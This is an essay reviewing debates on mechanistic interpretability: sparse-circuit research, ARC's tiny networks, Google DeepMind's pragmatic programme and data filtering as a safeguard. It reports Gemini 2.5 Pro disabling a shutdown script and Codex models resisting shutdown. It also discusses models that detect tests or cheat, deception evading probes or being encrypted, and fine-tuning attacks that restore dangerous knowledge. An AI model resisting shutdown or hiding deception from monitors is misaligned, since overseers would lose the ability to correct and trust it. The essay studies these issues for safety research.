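One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The whole circuit has nine connections.

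Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so with *k* open brackets among *n* tokens its output is roughly proportional to *k*/*n*. A second head checks whether this value is above a threshold, in which case the model closes two brackets. Gao and colleagues inferred that the model would fail on long nested lists, because *k*/*n* shrinks as *n* grows. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model close two brackets on a flat list by putting a stray open bracket in a comment before it. This is a small example of the benefit described in Gao's second argument, since people who knew how the model did the task could predict where it would go wrong.

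Gao contrasts these circuits with one that researchers found in 2022 for identifying indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The 2022 circuit has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao estimates that the new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

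| | Indirect-object circuit (2022) | Quotation-mark circuit (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Existing dense model | Sparse model trained for the purpose |
| Smallest unit | Whole attention head | Single neuron or channel |
| Size | Over two dozen heads | Two neurons and two attention channels |
| MLPs | Not explained | Explained where they belong to the circuit |
| Replacement for ablated parts | Average over examples of the task | Average over all the training data |

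The choice of average affects how strict the test is. An average over indirect-object sentences retains what those sentences have in common, such as mentioning two people, so the ablated parts can still help the circuit. An average over all the training data helps it much less. Gao and colleagues accept that even this is not the strictest test available, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

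### What changes when the network is built from scratch

The comparison is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the 2022 researchers explained a network that already existed, while Gao and colleagues built one that would be easier to explain. Their result shows that readable networks are possible, but not that people have become better at reading other networks. Gao admits in a footnote that this makes the comparison harder, though he guesses that his team's techniques will extend to existing models.

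Gao and colleagues estimate that readable networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models with the same ability. They don't expect these sparse models ever to match the leading ones. Instead, they hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and find patterns in them that also occur in larger dense models.

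Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

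Researchers can also train an existing model further to make its attention sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with the 2019 language model GPT-2 and compared the most important attention heads before and after on two tasks, including the indirect-object task. Only 40–50% of the heads were the same. The extra training had reorganised the computation, as its designers intended, so an explanation of the sparse version is at best a partial explanation of the original. The bracket failure is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because researchers predicted it from a sparse model and then found it in dense ones.

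### Results since then

Gao and colleagues found that wider sparse models were more capable and easier to interpret, but had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. A fairer test of full understanding would sample from the whole network.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran such a test on weights drawn at random from the MLP layers. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program describing those places. To check a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it didn't. For the description to pass, restoring the weight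 should recover at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The description must also work on new text and cover no more than half of the text.

In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no good description, even though these models were designed to be readable. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed. Some of the weights that failed may have several functions, or make sense only as part of a group. Even a passing description shows only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

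Other work from 2026 is limited to small models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) reports a method for turning small transformers into readable programs. It worked on transformers that were trained on simple algorithmic tasks and could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes five-layer models trained on children's stories. Their circuits are interpretable, but the neurons mostly track surface syntax, characters' states and simple story conventions, because models of this size can't represent much abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

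### Fully explaining 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, thinks that ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 weights, but it has not managed to fully understand the next largest it studied in depth, which has 432.

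ARC defines full understanding unusually precisely. An explanation must let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples and counting correct answers. ARC then adds up the coincidences that the explanation does not account for, counting one bit of "surprise" for each yes-or-no fact that the researchers simply had to look up. They fully understand the network if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Someone who checked all 144 sums of the clock network one by one would know its accuracy, but each correct answer would count as another coincidence.

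ARC's smallest worked example has ten weights and receives two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. The network answers by comparing two scores. The difference between them is

Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they agree to about one part in 2¹¹. This leaves a thin sliver of inputs with wrong answers, a fraction of about 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. The researchers looked up 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, made four comparisons, and checked two near-equalities at 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits,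 plausibly about as much as training had put in.

Checking region by region won't work for much deeper networks, where the number of regions grows exponentially. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the work for the network with 32 weights. The one with 432 weights has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers in turn and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found that one neuron roughly stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and others store the largest number with one item left out. They used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons are more densely connected, and the errors in the approximations add up. The researchers could not derive the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as one can estimate it by running random examples. ARC would consider doing so "a major research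 breakthrough".

Few interpretability researchers would accept ARC's standard as a definition of understanding, since a person could describe an algorithm correctly without knowing how often it fails. But it is a reasonable test of *full* understanding, because someone whose description leaves nothing out should be able to work out the error rate. ARC reported progress on this kind of estimate in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), with a method that beats random sampling on wide networks. Those networks still have their random starting weights, so they lack the learned structure that makes the 432 weights difficult.

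### Can one person hold it all?

The main objection to Gao's aim came from a commenter on his post, who asks what full understanding would be. It might mean that a person can answer any question about an AI without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because AI systems take in so much of the world's detail that no human can hold it all. Lillicrap and Kording had made a similar point with their balloons and clowns.

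The commenter argues that a person would need all the detail to answer even one question about the model perfectly, even if she could look up the relevant parts and take as long as necessary. She would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes her answer wrong. For example, someone who finds the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can't be certain that the model will refuse until she has ruled out every other mechanism that might override that circuit.

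A defender might give up certainty and aim for answers that are much more reliable than those from other methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but notes that when researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts often compensate, and that some attention heads work against the answer the rest of the model supports. The commenter also wonders why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious, but likes most of the research described that way and thinks much of it is more likely to apply to future systems.

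*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to a related worry, that complex systems have uselessly complex explanations, by comparing neural networks to living things. Biologists are not discouraged by the complexity of living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The comparison supports ambitious research but not the goal of complete understanding, since no biologist claims to understand an animal completely. Olah hopes that features come in families, which would address the worry about memory more directly, because people could learn a rule that generates a thousand features without memorising each one.

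Neither reply deals with hidden structure. Sparse networks help somewhat, because they limit the routes by which one part can affect another. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. A person could check each of them, but whatever arrives through those connections also needs explaining. The bracket circuit is harder to check, with 283 connections for its main channels and another 1,217 for parts left out of the researchers' description. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task beforehand. They expect that people may need AI tools to understand the circuits in more capable models, and they accept that some complex behaviour may have no simple description.

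If AI tools do the analysis, human memory is no longer the limit, but people then have to trust the tools. Olah was uneasy about using AI to check the safety of AI, partly because interpretability might then fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. He wanted humans to do the analysis themselves if at all possible, but mentioned a possible middle ground in which AI helps and humans still verify the important parts. This brings back some of the original difficulty, because someone has to decide which parts are important.

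Another commenter on Gao's post defends the ambitious aim by pointing to a problem with many safety methods, which find a signal of bad behaviour and then select or train models to reduce it. This rewards models in which the behaviour continues but the signal disappears. For example, a probe for deception detects one pattern of activations, and further training could move the deception into a different pattern. Someone with a full mechanistic account of the model could find out why the deception arose and correct the cause. The commenter thinks such an account might also be harder to evade under the same training pressure. A third commenter adds that, in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test.

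The argument is plausible because even an encrypted computation has to happen somewhere in the network, so a complete account would include it. The commenters cite no experiment that tests this. The argument also offers little support for an account with gaps, since training could push the hidden computation into the unexplained parts. ARC's researchers still have such gaps in their account of a network with 16 neurons.

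## The case for judging understanding by its use

Neel Nanda has felt the appeal of full mechanistic understanding. He worked out how the clock-arithmetic network adds, and Olah's work on image networks had persuaded him that people might come to understand everything important in a model. But in 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He now sees a high chance that interpretability will be a medium-sized deal, where he once saw a low chance of it being an incredibly big one.

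That December, his team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI, tries whatever methods might work, and tests its understanding by putting it to use.

### Why the team gave up on near-complete understanding

One of Nanda's reasons is that networks do many things at once. When someone asks a model which sport Michael Jordan played, it probably looks up the fact. But the word "Jordan" alone may also make "basketball" a little more likely, and so may basketball being a common sport. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that fully explaining an answer would mean tracking all such influences, and compared this to knowing that a man is speaking 1% faster than usual because he slept half an hour less.

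His team thinks that some of a network's structure is readable and accounts for the main features of its behaviour, but that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also affects performance. Researchers have had some success with the readable part and made little progress on the rest. Most existing techniques are also hard to apply to models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools. The team saw no sign that designing networks to be readable would become cheap enough for the leading models, and Gao and colleagues' own cost estimates support this.

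Nanda has also given up on the guarantee that Olah hoped for. He doubts that interpretability or any other method can ever prove a model free of deception, just as nobody can guarantee that a person will never betray them. If no guarantee is available, gaps in an explanation matter less, and the strongest reason for wanting a complete one disappears.

Meanwhile, models have become more interesting to study because some now detect when they are being tested or find ways to cheat on their tasks, which earlier models hardly did. Nanda's team wants ambitious research to continue as one bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good by working on a practical problem. More contentiously, it also thinks people should judge ambitious work by the same practical results as other research.

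### Choosing a proxy task

The team begins with a "North Star", a goal whose achievement would help prepare the world for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Researchers usually can't test progress towards such a goal directly because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task they can attempt on today's models. They check the proxy by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the North Star, and they need another task if it wouldn't.

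For example, developers may have to train a model on data that contains a misleading cue they can't remove, such as hints in every example that the model is in training. The North Star is to control what a model learns from such data. As a proxy task, two researchers supervised by the team tried to stop a model from learning an unwanted cue that appeared in every example of a dataset, without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by ablating the directions in the activations that represented the unwanted concepts.

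In other projects, researchers start from curiosity and look for a task afterwards. Two researchers compared a "reasoning model", which writes out long reasoning before it answers, with the base model it was built from. The two models' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but failed to do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. This proxy task has no direct use, but the result would be surprising if the guess were wrong.

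The team recommends doing such exploration in realistic settings. It also recommends setting a time limit in advance, ideally two weeks, and dropping the project if no task turns up by then. It holds work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because those models' quirks may not carry over to leading models. That standard applies to most of the evidence for the ambitious programme, including the work on ARC's tiny networks and Gao's sparse ones.

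A proxy task can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lied strategically. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the team's essay, treats this as a risk throughout the framework, and Barez and colleagues list how well proxies match the goals they stand for among the field's open problems. The team proposes to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal. This depends on somebody thinking of the right way, which is hardest when the goal concerns future models.

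### Starting with the simplest method

Once they have a task, the team's researchers first try simple methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). They turn to more complicated methods only if these fail. They admit that interpretability researchers, including themselves, tend to prefer sophisticated techniques because they are more satisfying.

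Their main example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's own models. The model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the machine would shut it down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers investigated without needing to examine the model's activations. They read its chain of thought, where it seemed confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model complied every time.

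The experiment rules out a strong drive to survive at any cost, at least in this setting. It is less useful for distinguishing confusion from a mild preference for finishing tasks, since a firm enough instruction might also override that preference. The team mentions that the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the internals of those models to find out why.

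Nanda's team used to think that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous than black-box ones. It now thinks both can mislead, and that rigour comes from testing rival hypotheses with several sorts of evidence. The team has therefore widened its work to include anything that uses a model's internals, even to steer the model without understanding it, or that tries to explain the model's behaviour, even without looking inside.

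### What the argument depends on

The team's main priority is that AGI goes well, and it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years, and that work that would help in that case is especially valuable. Someone who is confident that AGI is far away will feel less urgency. But the team would want frequent tests even then, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and research is slower without feedback.

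In its replies to objections, the team also assumes that, if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be roughly similar to today's language models. Gao's argument for ambitious research started from nearly the opposite assumption. The team replies that, even if future systems are very different, it is hard to predict which basic findings will carry over, and that much existing interpretability work does not carry over. This disagreement about future systems probably matters more than the one about curiosity, and no experiment on current models can settle it.

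The team also assumes that partial understanding is enough to be useful. They can point to results such as Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers used steering to make the model less aware that they were testing it.

### Insights that people can act on

A standard based on usefulness doesn't have to depend on a view about AGI. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide *actions* toward non-interpretability objectives". They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight. A developer might remove harmful training examples, or a doctor might overrule a diagnosis. The objectives can include improving a model's performance as well as making it safer, whereas Nanda's team cares mainly about safety.

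They rate work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well experiments support the claim that the action is useful outside interpretability. A proposal is concrete but unvalidated if it explains exactly what to do and nobody has tried it.

Orgad and colleagues rate a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues low on both. It proposed that the MLP layers of a transformer work like a memory in which a pattern in the input calls up stored information, but recommended no particular action. They rate a 2025 paper by Schut and colleagues high on both. The researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and used chess problems to teach them to grandmasters. The action was precise because the grandmasters had particular positions to study, and the researchers could check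 whether the grandmasters learned anything. Nanda, who admires the work, said they did.

Work that gets a low rating can still be valuable. Geva's idea helped lead to a method for editing facts in a model, published by Meng and colleagues in 2022, which Orgad and colleagues rate high on both dimensions. They say that exploratory work is essential to the field, but that researchers too seldom take the next step. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

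They also claim that a successful application is evidence that an insight is true and reflects the model rather than a quirk of the analysis. Nanda agrees. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after his team's essay appeared, he said that an objective task helps researchers find out whether an insight is true, while a North Star helps them judge whether it is useful. He has made the mistake he warns about. In an earlier paper, he thought he had good evidence for how a small model worked, but later research showed he was partly wrong.

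Meng's method shows the limits of this evidence. The researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when someone asked how to get there, it gave train directions to Rome. But as Nanda explained to 80,000 Hours, the edit was more like adding a very strong new record alongside the old one than finding the stored fact and replacing it. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome".

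An application can succeed even if part of the explanation behind it is false. Rosa's rule for the clock network is an extreme case. A success is good evidence only if a false explanation would probably have failed the same test. Orgad and colleagues ask for checks that make the test harder. Researchers should check whether an intervention leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, which would have exposed the problem with the Eiffel Tower, and whether the insight holds for other models. They should also compare their method with ordinary ones such as prompting. That comparison is important for judging usefulness but is weaker evidence of truth, because a correct explanation can still lead to a worse tool.

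### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

In a comment on the team's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. He thinks it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest breakthroughs will change the world. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories, while considering only plans that would work within ten years.

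Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's at Google DeepMind, replied that the "vast, vast majority of progress" comes from incremental work. He argued that people who think such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI should therefore usually prefer it. Ngo worried that incremental engineering relies on luck and can do harm as well as good, while principled science is more reliably beneficial. He clarified that he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence.

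Neither side's historical argument settles the question. Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, because curious people whose work led nowhere are mostly forgotten. But Shah's point about the majority of progress doesn't refute Ngo's argument either, if a few breakthroughs are worth more than all the incremental work they make possible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and that its time limits might sacrifice some of them. The team's members disagree about how much undirected exploration the field needs, but they claim that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team finds it hard to tell whether too many researchers work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular.

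Some evidence for Ngo's view comes from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which Nanda's team admires. The group explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One of its projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's usual persona. They could then ask whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Nanda's team accepts that the project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task, but attributes the group's success partly to excellent judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

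David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a similar case with the history of glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. A few years later Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, which the Venetian senators valued for spotting distant ships. He had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but he did, and he discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story supports both sides, because Galileo had no application in mind but did have a definite question and an instrument that practical glassmakers had made possible.

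### What survives the comparison with simpler methods

A different objection concerns which research will survive under the pragmatic standard. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh distinguishes two measures of progress: how much researchers have learned about a model, and how much they have improved some chosen result. A method can do well on either and badly on the other. Research on a model's internals is slow and expensive, and the pragmatic standard compares it with faster, cheaper black-box methods. Only projects that beat those methods will survive, whether or not they taught anyone anything. Over time, yogesh fears, people will recognise only improvements in the result as progress.

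The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, a tool Anthropic published in May 2026 that trains a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool could describe things that aren't there. These are serious faults in an explanation, but the essay doesn't show that the pressure to beat simpler methods caused them. The example is therefore a better illustration of the danger of mistaking a useful tool for an explanation than of the trap.

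Nanda's team has a partial answer. It says that a proxy task can simply be a prediction that would fail if an explanation were wrong, and that projects whose contribution is understanding have less need to beat other methods. The experiment with "Wait" was one of these. But the team also writes that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are new methods, and it considers comparison with other methods crucial for those. So by its own account, most of the work it values faces the pressure that yogesh describes.

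Later work by members of the team suggests that the two aims can coexist. DiffusionGemma is a language model that starts from a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions it carries over lists of numbers that people can't readily interpret, so much of its reasoning might be hidden. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) estimated that its longest stretch of unreadable computation could be 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding model that writes one token at a time. When they restricted the lists to the few most likely tokens at each position, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens with a probability above 3% were guesses at the final text or close to it. If people can read these intermediate states, the ratio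 falls to 1.1.

As a proxy task, the researchers measured how well a monitor could extract information from the model's written reasoning, and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as the ordinary model. They also included case studies of how it reasons, because understanding the differences might help people predict more powerful models of the same kind. These gave early evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't always reason in chronological order. But this is one paper from a well-funded team, so it can't show what happens to a whole field, and the clearest sign of the trap would be projects that researchers never start.

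### A means or a test

People may judge understanding by its use because they value it only as a means to something else, or because they think use is the best test of whether someone understands. Nanda's team holds the first view about its own work, since it wants AGI to go well and would happily achieve that without reverse-engineering anything. It recommends the second view to everyone, including scientists who simply want to know how networks work, because they too can fool themselves. Bau could accept the second view and reject the first, since he thinks the most important purpose of interpretability is to expand what people understand in a world full of intelligent machines.

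*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a stronger position, which it traces to the philosophers William James and John Dewey. On this view, two theories that lead to the same predictions and interventions are equivalent, and it makes no practical difference which one matches the model's "true" computation. The team's programme doesn't require this position. Someone can use practical tests and still believe that an explanation that passes them all may be false. That belief is also safer for an engineer, who can only test a limited range of interventions and may later need one that nobody tried.

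The two views lead to different decisions in the shutdown investigation. The researchers stopped once a clearer prompt made Gemini comply, which was sensible if they only needed to know whether its behaviour was a sign of danger. Someone who wanted to understand Gemini for its own sake would have had good reason to continue, because the researchers still did not know how the model weighs one instruction against another.

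## The case that control does not depend on understanding internals

Google DeepMind researchers got Gemini to accept being shut down by rewriting a prompt. Some people expect most control over AI to work this way. They think developers can get the behaviour they want by choosing prompts, training data and rewards and then testing the result, without having to explain the weights, which may be impossible.

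### Why a complex system may have no short explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare neural networks to the weather and the mind. All three are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts that influence each other weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a simpler explanation from a network of similar complexity.

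They also argue that an explanation short enough to fit in a person's short-term memory has to leave out exceptions, and that accidents often happen in those exceptional cases. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the model is more than a billion times larger. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

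The point about exceptions is serious for safety, but it also applies to descriptions of a model from the outside. "This model refuses dangerous requests" is also a short summary with exceptions. A short explanation of one behaviour sometimes reveals an exception. For example, Gao and colleagues worked out from a circuit that their model would miscount brackets in long lists.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model involved in a single task, and those parts performed worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in users'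 messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Their essay appeared in May 2025, before the sparse circuits work and Anthropic's use of steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that verdict now looks too harsh. But neither result shows that control requires an account of circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks and others have used to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. They point out that a model often behaves much as before when researchers delete entire layers, which suggests that its overall organisation matters more than any one component. In their view, people may need to read and change activations to control a model, but they don't need to know the mechanism that produces them.

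### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) think that people understand a network best through the recipe that produced it, meaning its objective, architecture and learning rule. They ask readers to imagine giving a trained image classifier to someone who has no idea how networks learn. That person could use it to classify images but do little else with it. Someone who knows the recipe could change the recipe to train a network for a different problem. Engineers at the time did look inside their networks, but mostly at histograms of activations and gradients, to check whether learning had stalled.

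Lillicrap and Kording are also more pessimistic than Hendrycks and Hiscott about high-level descriptions. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. A brain cell may be unlike any other and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a rough model might predict something limited, such as eye movements, but they doubt that any compact model could do what a brain does in a complicated world. A language model's weights seem more like the brain than the gas, because they retain the effects of a vast amount of text. If so, studying large-scale patterns of activity will also have limits, and the recipe may be the best thing to understand.

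Developers can't always predict what a training recipe will produce, as grokking showed. But they can train a model, test it, and change the recipe if they dislike the result. This kind of control requires some knowledge of how changes in training affect behaviour, but not of how the finished network computes its answers.

### Other ways to the same ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people who call for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that a program doesn't discriminate, and that they treat one possible solution as if it were the problem. She would rather discuss those goals directly. She also thinks "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical definition captures it.

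For example, a bank may want to know whether its lending model treats men and women alike. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers, without identifying any circuits. However, this test would miss bias if the model might be inferring sex from something else on the form, such as the applicant's job. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Krishnan could answer that the bank needs a better test. But to design one, the bank has to guess what the model might be relying on, which is already a guess about how the model works.

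Medicine offers the best-known precedent for relying on results. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, and researchers still can't explain its effect. Some treatments based on plausible causal theories, on the other hand, turned out to be mistakes. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, London considers carefully gathered evidence more reliable than the theories that are supposed to explain it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises doctors against straightforward use of black-box AI, but treats his argument as the best objection to its position.

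The comparison with medicine works well for a diagnostic program that does one job on a stable population of patients, but less well for a general-purpose language model. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, which acts the same way in a clinical trial as in ordinary use, whereas some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. Developers also replace their models often, so a new one has no long record. Many users try to get round a chatbot's safeguards, while few patients try to make their medicine fail.

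Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it undermines certain purposes, such as making sure that results generalise. Doctors could use aspirin without knowing its mechanism because they had good reason to expect the next patient to respond like the previous ones. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

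### What developers already steer from outside

Developers rely heavily on methods that don't require understanding a model's mechanisms, such as writing prompts, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and filtering the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Beam, a language model released that year, did their safety work through filtering and further training. They removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the data, trained one copy of the model for ability and another to follow a set of principles, and then trained the final model to learn from both.

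Fine-tuning a model to refuse questions about biological weapons usually doesn't remove the knowledge. If anyone can download the weights, an attacker can recover that knowledge with a little more training. Earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of such training, often far fewer.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from ever acquiring the knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of all documents. The milder filter, used in the last phase of training, passed such documents to a small classifier that let harmless ones back in. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

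The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on topics related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original version, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this second test, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and filtering had not reduced their general knowledge.

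The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. In this case, filtering lasted longer than a method that targets activations directly, even though it never involved examining them.

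O'Brien and colleagues describe the limits of filtering. A filtered model can still use dangerous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt containing such information. Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could run more. Suitable data may be harder to get, since the test and its associated documents had cost over $200,000 to make.

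Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could match the performance of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute. The effect was smaller in smaller models, so filtering may become more effective as models grow. Filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to label the tokens, so a tool for examining one model's internals helped them control another model through its training data.

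Other developers have adopted the approach. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the preferred safeguard for biological models such as Evo 2, whose training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other eukaryotes. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main baseline and investigates whether the excluded text could help make a model even harder to retrain. These results are good evidence for Lillicrap and Kording's view, because the researchers used their understanding of where models get knowledge to control what the models knew.

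### Does a good controller need a model?

A well-known theorem seems to contradict this. Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system must make a model of it. If that applied straightforwardly to AI, developers who can't model a network couldn't reliably control it.

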